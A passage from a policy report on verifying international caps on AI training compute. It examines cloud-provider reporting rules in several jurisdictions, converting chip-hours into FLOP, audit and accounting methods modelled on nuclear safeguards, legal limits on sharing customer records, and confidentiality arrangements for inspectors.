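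Unlike the American proposal, the Act treats European and foreign developers alike. However, it covers only models placed on the EU market, so a company that trained a larger model in Europe for purely internal use might never have to notify anyone. The Act also exempts systems built exclusively for military purposes. A treaty that limited training itself would need to cover both cases.

The AI Act doesn't require cloud companies to identify their customers or report their training runs. The Commission could ask a developer how many operations it used, but it would have no routine report from the cloud company to check the answer against. A separate EU energy law requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for about 400 H100s, to report their energy use and data traffic every year. The figures are for whole facilities and aren't broken down by customer,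 but they could help a verifier judge whether a data center's bills are plausible.

China's Counterterrorism Law requires telecommunications and internet businesses to check who their clients are, and its Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep logs for at least six months. Cloud companies routinely ask for an identity document or a business license before they activate an account. This establishes the account holder's name, but a company with a genuine license can still be renting chips for somebody else.

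Since August 2023, China has required companies to undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China if they offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion or mobilizing people. The rules don't set a FLOP threshold. They also exempt research and development that doesn't reach the public, so a laboratory could train a model of any size without filing if it didn't make the model available to the public.

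The Chinese state may learn more in other ways. Network operators have to assist the police and security services, so the government could probably obtain a customer's file. In 2025 the industry ministry announced a plan to connect public computing centers and give their resources standard identifiers, to help users find spare capacity. Officials running such a network might see how busy each center was, but the plan doesn't create a register of training runs.

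### Records kept abroad for Washington

Some of the countries that host chips for foreign customers keep records mainly because the United States controls the chip supply. The United Arab Emirates, for example, needs American licenses for advanced chips, so its companies have a strong incentive to satisfy BIS about their customers. In February 2026, G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, announced a framework that aims to show how customers use its data centers. Avellar and Grunewald say the framework is still being developed and is meant for a group of countries in Pax Silica, an American-led technology partnership.

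Singapore has been in a similar position since the November rule, which also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with an American parent are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Neither Singapore nor the Emirates appears to have its own law requiring cloud companies to report large training runs. China could ask either government for the records that American licenses produce, but it would have no obvious right to them, and that government might fear losing its chip supply if it agreed.

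### The missing records on domestic training

A rule about foreign customers does not cover domestic training, which a treaty partner would most want to know about. Under a US-China training limit, China would mainly want evidence about American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The 2024 proposal would have exempted an account once the provider had established that the customer and all its beneficial owners were "U.S. persons". Under the November 2026 rule, providers look for customers from China and other embargoed countries. China would therefore learn mostly about Chinese companies, even if the United States handed over every customer record these rules produced.

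Domestically, the 2023 executive order required American companies to report on their training of the largest models, and owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and capacity. The government relied on developers and owners to report their own activities, and the duty ended with the order. Heim and colleagues had suggested that cloud companies also record and validate domestic customers whose use reached the frontier threshold, which would have given the government a second source. The threshold was so high that this would have affected only a few customers.

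The table includes the abandoned American proposal because it is the closest any of these governments has come to making cloud companies report training runs.

| Jurisdiction and rule | Who reports | What | To whom | Sharing abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: 2024 proposal, never in force | Cloud companies, including on behalf of foreign resellers | Foreign customers' large training runs, with estimated operations | Commerce Department | No arrangement for it |
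| United States: November 2026 export rule, in force | Companies seeking licenses for chips or data centers | Large-scale access by companies from China and other embargoed countries | BIS | Generally confidential, with a national-interest exception |
| European Union: AI Act, in force | Developers | General-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission | Possible with regulators under a confidentiality arrangement |
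| European Union: energy reporting, in force | Data-center operators | Energy use and data traffic, without customer names | European database | The EU publishes aggregate figures |
| China: generative AI rules, in force | Companies offering certain AI services to the public | Security assessments and algorithm details | Cyberspace Administration of China | Would probably need state approval |
| UAE and Singapore: American license terms | Chip exporters and licensed data centers | Chip inventories or customer checks, depending on the license | BIS | Already goes to the United States, with no equivalent right for China |

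## Turning billing and usage records into training compute

To check a developer's own figure for the size of a training run, a verifier would have to convert the chip-hours on the developer's cloud bill into FLOP.

### From chip-hours to FLOP

The conversion multiplies four numbers:

FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds

Suppose a customer rents 100,000 H100s for 30 days, or 2.592 million seconds. At a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 40% utilization, the chips perform

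100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The bill would list 72 million chip-hours. If a treaty capped training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, the customer would have narrowly exceeded the cap. If any one of the four numbers were actually 4% lower, the run would be within the limit.

Regulators already tolerate much larger errors. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act use the same formula and allow developers an error of 30%. A developer that reported 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP could have used anything from about 0.73 × 10²⁶ to 1.35 × 10²⁶. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer had published that training an image model took 200,000 hours on A100s, an older Nvidia chip. The Commission assumed 50% utilization and got about 10²³ FLOP.

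The number of chips is the most reliable of the four inputs. It comes from the contract and the provider's log of the servers assigned to each account. Heim and colleagues consider it very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter this information. The number can still overstate the size of a training run, because a customer may hold some servers in reserve or use them for something else.

The number of seconds is nearly as reliable when a customer rents on demand, because providers bill those rentals in units ranging from a second to an hour. Reserved capacity is billed in units of days to months, and a reserved month is billed the same whether the chips worked for 30 days or 20. This error also runs in only one direction, overstating the time worked, because a customer can leave a chip idle but can't use it for more than 24 hours a day.

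The manufacturer's data sheet gives a chip's peak speed, which depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. The figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is for 16-bit numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) puts the speed with 8-bit numbers at about twice that, and describes 16 bits as the industry standard and 8 bits as promising. A provider wouldn't normally know which format the customer had chosen. The Commission counts operations equally in every format, so a customer that switched to 8-bit numbers at the same utilization would perform about 2.07 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the same bill.

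Utilization is the least certain input. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for training language models, which would put the example between 0.52 × 10²⁶ and 1.56 × 10²⁶. Baker and colleagues give a range from less than 1% to around 90% across all kinds of AI work. Some providers read utilization from counters on the chips. Others could estimate it from power draw, although power doesn't rise in proportion to the work done.

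To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later. A counter on the chip includes the repeated operations, but the Commission lets developers leave them out. Unless a treaty specified which count to use, a provider and a developer could report different totals for the same run, even if both were honest.

The developer can also estimate the FLOP from the model's design, with no hardware records at all. Language models train on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to produce an output, and the software performs about four more to work out the adjustments. The total is therefore

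FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

A common shortcut estimates training compute as six FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with a trillion parameters, trained on 17.3 trillion tokens, would need about 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues found that this shortcut gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a more detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10²⁵.

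Comparing this figure with the bill is a reasonable but loose check, because estimates from hardware and from design can differ by up to a factor of two. Erben and colleagues suggest a gap of more than tenfold as an example of one implausible enough to count as evidence of non-compliance. A developer that declared half the compute it had used would probably not be caught.

### Compute provisioning audits

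Avellar and Grunewald build their proposed audits of cloud customers, which they call compute provisioning audits, around this formula. The audits would be useful if the United States decided to limit how much computing foreign providers with American chips could supply to certain customers. Each audit has four steps:

1. The provider gathers its logs, bills and any usage measurements under each customer's identifier.
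2. It calculates each customer's FLOP with the formula. If it can't measure utilization, it applies a default value to the billed chip-hours or infers the FLOP from power consumption.
3. It adds up all of a customer's jobs and checks the total against the chip-hours it billed.
4. Twice a year, it reports each customer's total to the Bureau of Industry and Security or an accredited auditor, along with the supporting records.

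In the example, the logs would show 100,000 chips assigned for 30 days, which at a default utilization of 40% would give 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The provider would confirm that it billed 72 million chip-hours and submit the result, possibly several months after the run ended.

The provider carries out every step. The check in step 3 compares the provider's own logs and bills, so it would catch a clerical mistake but not a provider that had changed both. No outsider is involved until the report arrives, and the accreditation system for auditors doesn't exist yet.

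Avellar and Grunewald give the audit their lowest maturity rating, "novel", and rate its effectiveness "medium", meaning it provides meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor could evade it. They also rate it "relatively invasive", meaning it needs limited or remote access to a company's systems, so they suggest auditing only customers above some threshold of chip-hours in high-risk countries. The ratings are the researchers' judgments rather than test results. The researchers also assume an adversary trying to obtain or use restricted chips, whereas a treaty verifier would have to consider that the provider itself might be helping to hide a run.

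Because a customer can split its use among several providers, the audit would probably also require providers to share data with one another. Avellar and Grunewald propose an information-sharing platform like those banks use to spot fraud across institutions. Cloud companies would have to tell their competitors, or an intermediary that served them all, how much their largest customers were buying.

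### A yearly balance of chip-hours

Auditing customers one by one doesn't reveal chips that the provider billed to nobody. To find those, the verifier has to compare the total chip-hours available with the chip-hours accounted for. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the aim as showing that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation.

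A fleet of 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year. Its balance might look like this, with invented figures for the uses:

| Entry | Million chip-hours |
|---|---:|
| Capacity: 100,000 chips × 8,760 hours | 876.0 |
| Declared training runs | 250.0 |
| Serving models to users | 420.0 |
| Experiments and small jobs | 90.0 |
| Repairs and documented idle time | 89.7 |
| **Remainder** | **26.3** |

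The remaining 3% of capacity is unaccounted for. At 40% utilization it could have performed about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, too little to exceed a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. With a million chips, the same 3% would come to about 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for three training runs that each exceed the cap.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours at this utilization. That is 7.9% of the chip-hours that 100,000 chips provide in a year and 0.79% for a million chips, so the records have to be accurate to about 8% in the first case and 0.8% in the second. A developer that reached 60% utilization with 8-bit numbers would need only a third as many hours, so the records would have to be accurate to about 2.6% and 0.26%.

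The largest fleets are now nearer to the million-chip case. The research group Epoch AI measures them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same combined peak speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's fleet at about 1.74 million at the end of 2025 and Anthropic's at 1.19 million, most of them rented. Epoch AI puts a single site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at about 1.1 million from July 2026. Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were probably operating worldwide at the end of 2025.

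| Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of a year's chip-hours needed for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---:|---:|
| Huawei's Horinger site | 81,000 | 9.8% |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 0.72% |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | 1.19 million | 0.67% |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 0.45% |
| World, end of 2025 | 16 million | 0.05% |

These percentages assume 40% utilization and a fleet that stays the same size all year. Under a fixed cap, larger fleets need more accurate records, so American companies would need more accurate records than a site like Horinger. The requirement also gets harder to meet over time, because the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

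A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would be well below what developers already use. As of mid-2026, the largest known training run was Grok 4's, by Elon Musk's AI company, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If governments set the cap at 10²⁷ FLOP instead, records for the million-chip fleet would need to be accurate to within 8%. This would make verification much easier, but the treaty would permit runs twice the size of Grok 4's.

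A monthly balance would be frequent enough to expose a developer in a hurry, even though Colossus 2, with a million chips, could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in less than three days. The run would take almost 10% of that month's chip-hours. A monthly balance would do little to expose a patient developer, who could set aside 8,000 chips, or 0.8% of the fleet, for the whole year.

Errors in the capacity figure matter just as much as errors in the uses. Epoch AI's 90% range for OpenAI's capacity runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, so outside estimates like this are far too rough to use as the capacity figure. The dates when chips arrive also matter, because fleets grow during the year. If a provider recorded the arrival of 100,000 new chips 30 days late, the balance would be missing 72 million chip-hours, the same amount that the run in the worked example needed.

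A customer could also hide a training run by overstating the chip-hours that a declared run took. Baker and colleagues suggest calculating how many hours an efficient run would have needed for the declared FLOP, and accepting only those hours. If the verifier assumes 50% utilization, it will accept 57.6 million chip-hours for the example. An honest customer that reached only 40% would then have another 14.4 million hours to explain. But if the verifier assumes 40% and the customer secretly reached 50%, the customer could use 14.4 million hours for another 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of undeclared training. Baker and colleagues would lean towards the stricter assumption of higher utilization, and reduce false alarms by helping honest developers run their chips more efficiently.

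### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have drawn up balances like this for decades. For each period, they take a plant's opening stock of plutonium or uranium, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what the operator measures at the end. The difference is called "material unaccounted for", and it is rarely zero, because measurements are imprecise and some material sticks to pipes or leaves with the waste.

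The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. At a plant that separates eight tonnes a year, a 1% accounting error comes to 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth. The agency therefore supplements material accounting with seals, cameras and inspections. A fixed FLOP cap is hard to verify across a million chips for the same reason, since a small percentage error in their total compute could exceed the cap.

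In 2003, Japanese officials disclosed that the Tokai reprocessing plant had produced 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected over a quarter of a century, a shortfall of about 3%. They attributed most of it to radioactive decay, overestimates of how much plutonium had been in the spent fuel, and plutonium in the waste, which still existed for investigators to examine.

A provider could hide a forbidden training run by recording the chips it used as idle, because computing leaves no material to measure afterwards. Counting chips on December 31 doesn't reveal what they did in March, and a chip that trained a forbidden model looks like one that sat idle. A plant operator who reports that 20 kilograms of plutonium are still in the store has to produce them, whereas a provider that reports 20 million chip-hours as idle can only produce more logs. Meters and other measurements independent of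 the provider would help if they had been installed before the training run. The forbidden model would still exist, but it could be hidden on a handful of disks.

Computing is in some ways easier to account for than nuclear material. Chips come in whole numbers, so counting them is simpler than measuring plutonium dissolved in acid. Nobody can stockpile chip-hours either, because an hour that a chip spends idle can't be used later. Baker and colleagues argue that chips also suit accounting better than data and algorithms do, because chips are fairly specialized and take up more physical space.

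### What the sum cannot settle

Even perfectly balanced records show only how many chip-hours a customer used, not what it used them for. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between serving its products and research and development. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's 2024 research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. The Commission doesn't count exploratory experiments towards a model's training compute, so an honest developer could be billed for several times more compute than it had to declare.

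Providers have some clues about what kind of job a customer is running. Heim and colleagues expect large training runs to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between the chips and little traffic to the outside world. Serving a chatbot, by contrast, requires steady traffic to and from users. Six cloud companies told them in interviews that providers often already collect this sort of data to improve their services.

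Software can learn to recognize such patterns. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier, trained on data from more than 3,000 jobs at MIT, that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. This is encouraging, but identifying the type of model is a different task from telling training from serving. Researchers had also run most of the jobs in such studies themselves, on a small range of hardware, and none of the jobs was disguised. A customer with something to hide could add fake traffic or vary the load, though this would probably slow the job.

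A 5% error rate could also produce more false alarms than correct detections. If providers ran 1,000 large jobs in a year and ten were forbidden training runs, a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time would flag nine or ten of those runs, along with about 50 innocent jobs. Each flag would require asking a company what it was doing, and might lead to a diplomatic dispute. This error rate might be acceptable for choosing which customers to question, but it is clearly too high for a flag to count as proof of a violation.

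Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and serving less clear. A model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to favor what worked. Producing the attempts is the same kind of computation as answering users' questions, and the developer can do it on separate chips from those that make the adjustments. A provider might reasonably classify the chips that produce the attempts as serving a model and the others as training one.

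The result then depends on the treaty's definitions. Suppose two-thirds of the FLOP in the example went into attempts and one-third into adjustments. Counting both gives 1.04 × 10²⁶, just over the cap, while counting only the adjustments gives about 3.5 × 10²⁵. The Commission's general rule is to count all computing that contributes to a model's abilities. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, the computing used to generate all 100 counts. Erben and colleagues would have preferred to leave out data generated by other models, partly because it is hard to tell from a dataset which model produced it. They acknowledge, however, that the AI Act supports including it.

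Heim and colleagues recommend that providers record how fast a customer is computing as well as its total compute, so that they can catch a developer that trains in stages at one provider after another. The developer in the example would need 100,000 chips at a time to finish in 30 days, and a provider could notice use on that scale even if the developer left after a week.

That doesn't help if the developer splits the run across several sites at once. Scher and Thiergart warn that data centers with around 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run, and 20 of those would match the example. Providers meter the data that enters and leaves their buildings, so heavy traffic between two sites might be a sign of a split run. But using several providers isn't suspicious in itself. For example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main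 suppliers in 2026.

Finally, the same number of FLOP produces a better model each year as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a developer could use 10²⁶ FLOP in 2029 to build a model that would have taken 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026. Developers could then build the models the treaty was meant to prevent, even if all records were accurate and all customers complied.

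Governments could lower the cap to keep up with algorithmic progress. After three halvings it would be 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the verifier would need records accurate to 1% for a fleet of 100,000 chips and to 0.1% for a fleet of a million, even if neither fleet had grown. Scher and Thiergart count algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verifying any agreement of this kind, and better record-keeping by cloud providers can't slow it.

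## What the law lets a provider or state hand over

A verifier can convert chip-hours into FLOP only if it can lawfully obtain the chip-hour records. Even a provider that wants to share them may break a law or a contract by doing so. Which laws apply depends on where the customer, the chips and the files are.

Suppose a company in Singapore rents 20,000 H100s for 90 days from an American provider's local data center. The customer's parent company is in Shenzhen. At 40% utilization, the chips could perform about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A treaty requires states to declare training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and no state has declared one at this site. The verifier, an international inspectorate, asks for the customer's name, owners, contract and chip-hours. The United States, China and Singapore have signed the treaty but haven't yet changed their laws to implement it. The provider keeps the account file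 on servers in Virginia and Singapore, while the documents showing who owns the parent are in Shenzhen.

### American law and the provider's file

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what American providers may disclose about their customers. It covers computer storage and processing offered to the public, which probably includes renting out chips. Its main restriction, section 2702 of the U.S. Code (*Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*), bars a provider from giving anyone the contents of an account, here roughly the customer's code, data and models, without consent or another exception. The provider may give records about the customer to anyone except a "governmental entity", which the Code defines as an American federal, state or local body. It could therefore volunteer the Singapore file to the inspectorate or the Chinese government, but not to the US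 Commerce Department unless an exception applied.

An American cloud provider would probably refuse to give customer records directly to a foreign government. Outside emergencies, American companies generally make foreign governments go through the US government, even for records the companies could lawfully disclose, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2017). Large cloud contracts also tend to include confidentiality clauses, so a customer could sue a provider that disclosed its records voluntarily. These clauses usually allow disclosure under a binding legal order, often after the provider has warned the customer. The customer's consent would remove both obstacles, and a treaty could make consent a condition of renting chips in bulk.

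If the provider refuses, the US government might compel it. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers to produce records they control wherever they store them (18 U.S.C. § 2713), so keeping the file in Singapore wouldn't exempt it. But the government still needs grounds for an order. The Stored Communications Act mainly serves criminal investigations, and an undeclared training run isn't a crime. The Commerce Department may already have part of the file because of the November export rule, but the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority.

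The CLOUD Act also lets some foreign governments send orders directly to American providers, under agreements with the United States. *Untapping the Full Potential of CLOUD Act Agreements*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists two such agreements, with Britain and Australia. These agreements wouldn't help verify limits on AI training, because the U.S. Code restricts the orders to serious crime and requires each one to identify a specific person or account. A foreign government also can't use them to collect information for another government or to target Americans. China therefore couldn't use such orders to learn about American developers, even if it somehow met the Act's human-rights conditions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) also rules out administrative inquiries and bulk collection, which make up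 much of a verifier's work.

That leaves mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks a second to obtain evidence under the second government's law. It is also meant for criminal cases, and CSIS cites a 2013 estimate that requests to the United States took about 10 months on average. Singapore might be quicker, since it could order the data center on its territory to produce the file, and its data-protection law covers individuals rather than companies.

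### European and Chinese limits

European law would matter if the provider ran the account through, for example, an Irish subsidiary. Under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign court or agency's demand for personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, though other legal grounds for a transfer may exist. Personal data would include the names of the customer's directors and owners, but not a company's chip-hours. Article 32 of the EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to prevent foreign government access to non-personal data held in Europe where that access would conflict with EU or national law.

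China's restrictions apply most clearly to the documents in Shenzhen. Article 36 of its Data Security Law forbids organizations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval (translated in DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021). It also binds multinational companies with operations in China, according to Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021). Fines run up to 1 million yuan. In serious cases, they can reach 5 million yuan (about $700,000), and the authorities can also close the business. Article 41 of China's personal information law places a similar restriction on personal data (reproduced in Prighter's *Rules for Cross-border Provision of Personal Information*).

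A treaty inspectorate may not count as a judicial or law-enforcement body, but a cautious company would surely ask for approval first. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2021) pointed out that the law doesn't identify the approving authority, so the company might not know whom to ask.

Article 36 doesn't cover the copies in Virginia and Singapore, but China could still object to their disclosure under Article 2, which provides for legal liability when data handling abroad harms its national security. In April 2026, China also issued rules against foreign measures that it considers unlawful attempts to exercise jurisdiction abroad. Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) reports that nobody may help enforce such measures, and that foreign companies that do can be put on a "malicious entity list". White & Case's *China issues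 new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* explains that a listed company could have its Chinese assets frozen, though the Ministry of Justice can let Chinese companies comply with a foreign measure case by case. The South China Morning Post reported that the European Chamber of Commerce in China criticized the rules' "broad scope, vague language and wide discretion".

Under these rules, it matters where a request comes from. China could treat an American order for the Singapore file as unlawful, particularly if it suspected the purpose was export control. It would have much less reason to object to a request under a treaty it had signed.

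State secrets are harder to obtain. China's secrets law covers defense, science and technology, among other fields, so officials could classify the fact that a laboratory works for the military, along with any contract that reveals it. The counter-espionage law, as revised in 2023, also covers unclassified data related to "national security and interests". An auditor who collected customer records in China without clear permission could be arrested. American providers have classified contracts too, and their employees could go to prison for disclosing them.

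### What a treaty could override

Most of these obstacles are ordinary laws or contracts, which governments could change when they carried out the treaty.

| Obstacle | What could remove it |
|---|---|
| Stored Communications Act | An act of Congress, or the customer's consent |
| Limits on CLOUD Act agreements | An act of Congress creating a separate route for treaty requests |
| Article 48 of the EU regulation | The treaty itself, if the EU or the member state concerned joins |
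| Article 36 of China's Data Security Law | Standing approval from the Chinese government for treaty requests |
| State-secrets laws | Declassification, or an exception that governments would probably resist |
| Confidentiality clauses and trade-secret claims | A legal duty to disclose, with limits on further use |

Neither Congress nor a treaty can override the US Constitution, as the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957). The Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, gives a provider's own business records some protection. In 2015 the Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because it gave hotels no chance to have a neutral official review the demand first. A cloud provider would probably be entitled to seek the same review, which could make it hard to answer a verifier within the five days that Scher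 and colleagues' draft treaty allows.

Under the 1998 law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, officials can apply for a warrant if a plant's owner refuses to admit inspectors. Trade secrets can count as property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government might have to compensate a company whose secrets it disclosed. Compensation would make verification more expensive but would not necessarily prevent it.

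The EU has similar limits. In 2017 its Court of Justice found that a draft agreement to send airline passengers' data to Canada violated fundamental rights, and the two sides had to renegotiate it. In China the obstacle is more political than constitutional, since the government that signs the treaty also controls the approvals for handing over data.

### Usage figures and invasive disclosure

Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring*, a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, that American law would probably let the government require objective usage figures from cloud companies, but not unlimited access to what customers are computing.

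The argument about usage figures relies on *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), in which the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment didn't protect the numbers a person had dialed. The caller had given them to the telephone company, which recorded them for its own business purposes. Lu reasons that the amount of computing a customer buys and the provider's usage logs are similar to dialed numbers.

Lu compares encrypting data and models to locking a briefcase, which can give the owner a reasonable expectation of privacy. A provider may search its own systems for its own reasons, as Google does for images of child abuse. But if a law forced it to inspect customers' training data, a court might treat the provider as a government agent, in which case the search would have to comply with the Fourth Amendment.

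Lu also considers the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts tend to accept a duty to disclose commercial information that is factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome to provide. A report that an account used 43.2 million chip-hours should meet that test. The 2024 American proposal would also have required providers to judge whether a foreign customer's model might help with cyberattacks, and Lu expects courts to examine such a duty more strictly.

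Lu's final objection is that making a provider write software to break its own encryption would be compelled speech. This seems weaker than the rest of the argument. Apple raised the point in 2016, when the FBI wanted help unlocking a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got in another way and the court never ruled on it. Some scholars argue that purely functional code isn't speech.

No court has ruled on this kind of monitoring, and even the protection for usage figures might change. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for phone-location records, even though a phone company held them, because they revealed so much about a person's movements. A minute-by-minute log of a company's chips is less intimate, but a developer could argue that it exposes the company's research, so monthly totals would be safer.

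The customer in Singapore probably couldn't use most of these arguments, because the Supreme Court has held that the Fourth Amendment doesn't generally protect foreigners' property abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic could use them, so the constitutional limits would mostly restrict what China could learn about American developers.

National totals raise fewer legal problems. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sharing Cyberthreat Information Under 18 USC § 2702(a)(3)* (2014) concludes that providers may voluntarily give the government aggregate data that reveals nothing about a particular customer. A provider's total chip-hours would normally qualify, but perhaps not if one developer rented nearly all its chips.

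Lu acknowledges that monitoring may become less useful as regulators receive less information. The loss is considerable for a training limit, because the law gives the strongest protection to the code and data that might show what the chip-hours were used for.

### What a rival could learn

Customer records contain useful intelligence even without any code. The Singapore file would show when the company started and stopped using 20,000 chips, so a competitor could estimate the size of the company's next model and perhaps its release date. Files from every provider would reveal the country's chip stocks by type and location. The United States could use them to look for smuggled Nvidia chips or work out how many usable chips Huawei was making. China could learn which buildings American developers depended on most, which would help anyone planning to hack or sabotage those sites.

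A client list would show competitors which customers to poach and what they pay. It might also identify military users. A defense contractor's account is sensitive even if nobody knows what the contractor is computing, because a sudden increase in use might reveal that an operation is coming.

Chinese officials would have good reason to fear that verification would be used for espionage, because it has happened before. American newspapers reported in early 1999 that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s to eavesdrop on Iraqi government communications. Outsiders can also steal information from honest inspectors. In 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers it had caught trying to hack the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). A verifier holding the customer records of every large cloud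 company would be at least as attractive a target.

The Singapore company's more immediate worry is that it could lose its chips if someone proves that its parent is Chinese, because it uses far more than the roughly 750 H100s at which the November export rule applies. A treaty could forbid governments to use verification records for export control, but China would have trouble enforcing the ban because American officials could always say they had learned about the company from another source.

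The United States might not learn much more about this customer from verification than it could already find out, since it has legal power over the provider and writes the export rules. The greater loss of secrecy would come from disclosing records held in China and from American records reaching Beijing. Scher and colleagues' draft gives little protection against either, because both governments receive everything unfiltered.

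The United States has similar reservations about foreign inspectors. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it insisted that no samples from American sites leave the country for analysis. The 1998 law implementing the convention also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. It would be hard to persuade China to accept more intrusive inspections than the United States accepted for chemical weapons.

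### Letting inspectors see less

Arms-control treaties have dealt with these fears for decades, mostly by limiting who sees the information or how much they see. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidentiality, under which the OPCW grades information by sensitivity and gives staff only what they need for their work. Employees sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The OPCW can discipline an employee who leaks information, but it isn't liable for the leak. The International Atomic Energy Agency also forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets, and states can object to individual inspectors.

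Under a similar system, the inspectorate could read the whole Singapore file and tell governments only whether it had found a problem. Inspectors would lose little certainty, but governments would have to rely on the inspectors' judgment. Governments may accept that for a small chemical plant, but the United States and China might be less willing to trust an international official's conclusions about each other's largest AI projects.

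The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows *managed access*, in which a site admits inspectors but protects things unrelated to the treaty. During a challenge inspection, which one state can demand if it suspects another of cheating, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also ask inspectors to pick rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If the host restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to show compliance in another way. No state used a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well this would work in a real dispute.

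A cloud provider could adapt managed access by blacking out prices and technical contacts while leaving the owners and chip-hours visible. But inspectors couldn't be sure that a blacked-out line hid a price rather than a second account. If they also chose files at random, opening 20 from a provider with 200 large customers, they would have only a 10% chance of seeing any particular customer's file.

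Inspectors could also read the records on the host's premises and leave them there. Nuclear inspectors already do this with building designs that a state considers especially sensitive. The agency can examine such a design in the country without taking a copy, as long as the design remains available for another look. Similarly, the inspectorate could read the account file at the Singapore data center and the ownership documents in Shenzhen. China would probably still have to approve the Shenzhen visit under Article 36, since showing someone a document may count as providing it.

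Reading rooms make it much harder to compare records. A developer that rented from three providers might appear under three names in three countries, and inspectors who couldn't take copies would have to spot the connection from memory or any notes the hosts let them keep. They also couldn't run their own software on the files, though they could at least use a cryptographic commitment to check whether a file had changed between visits.

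The most restrictive option is to answer only yes or no. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a way to check plutonium from dismantled weapons without revealing the weapons' design. A detector would measure a sealed container, and inspectors behind a barrier would see only a green or red light. The light would show whether the plutonium met agreed criteria. The states never put the system into use. One difficulty was that inspectors had to trust the equipment while the host had to be sure it leaked nothing.

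Lu suggests using privacy-preserving technology in a similar way. For the Singapore customer, a program could read the file, perhaps on a machine that used confidential computing, and report whether the account had exceeded 7 million H100-hours, roughly enough for 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilization. The result would be yes, but the inspectorate wouldn't know whether the true figure was 8 million or 43.2 million. A no would also be hard to interpret if the customer had another account elsewhere.

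The verifier could ask more questions, but each answer would reveal more. If the verifier already knew that a customer had used between zero and 64 million chip-hours, six well-chosen yes-or-no questions would narrow that to a range of one million. To prevent this, governments would have to agree on the permitted questions in advance, and a verifier that got a surprising answer would have to ask for the file after all.

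## Exchanging records between governments: the financial intelligence model

Governments already exchange confidential files about bank customers. The files record who owns an account and how much money has gone through it. A verifier would want similar information about who owns a cloud account and how much computing it has used. Egan and Heim suggest adapting this system for AI computing, as do Heim and colleagues.

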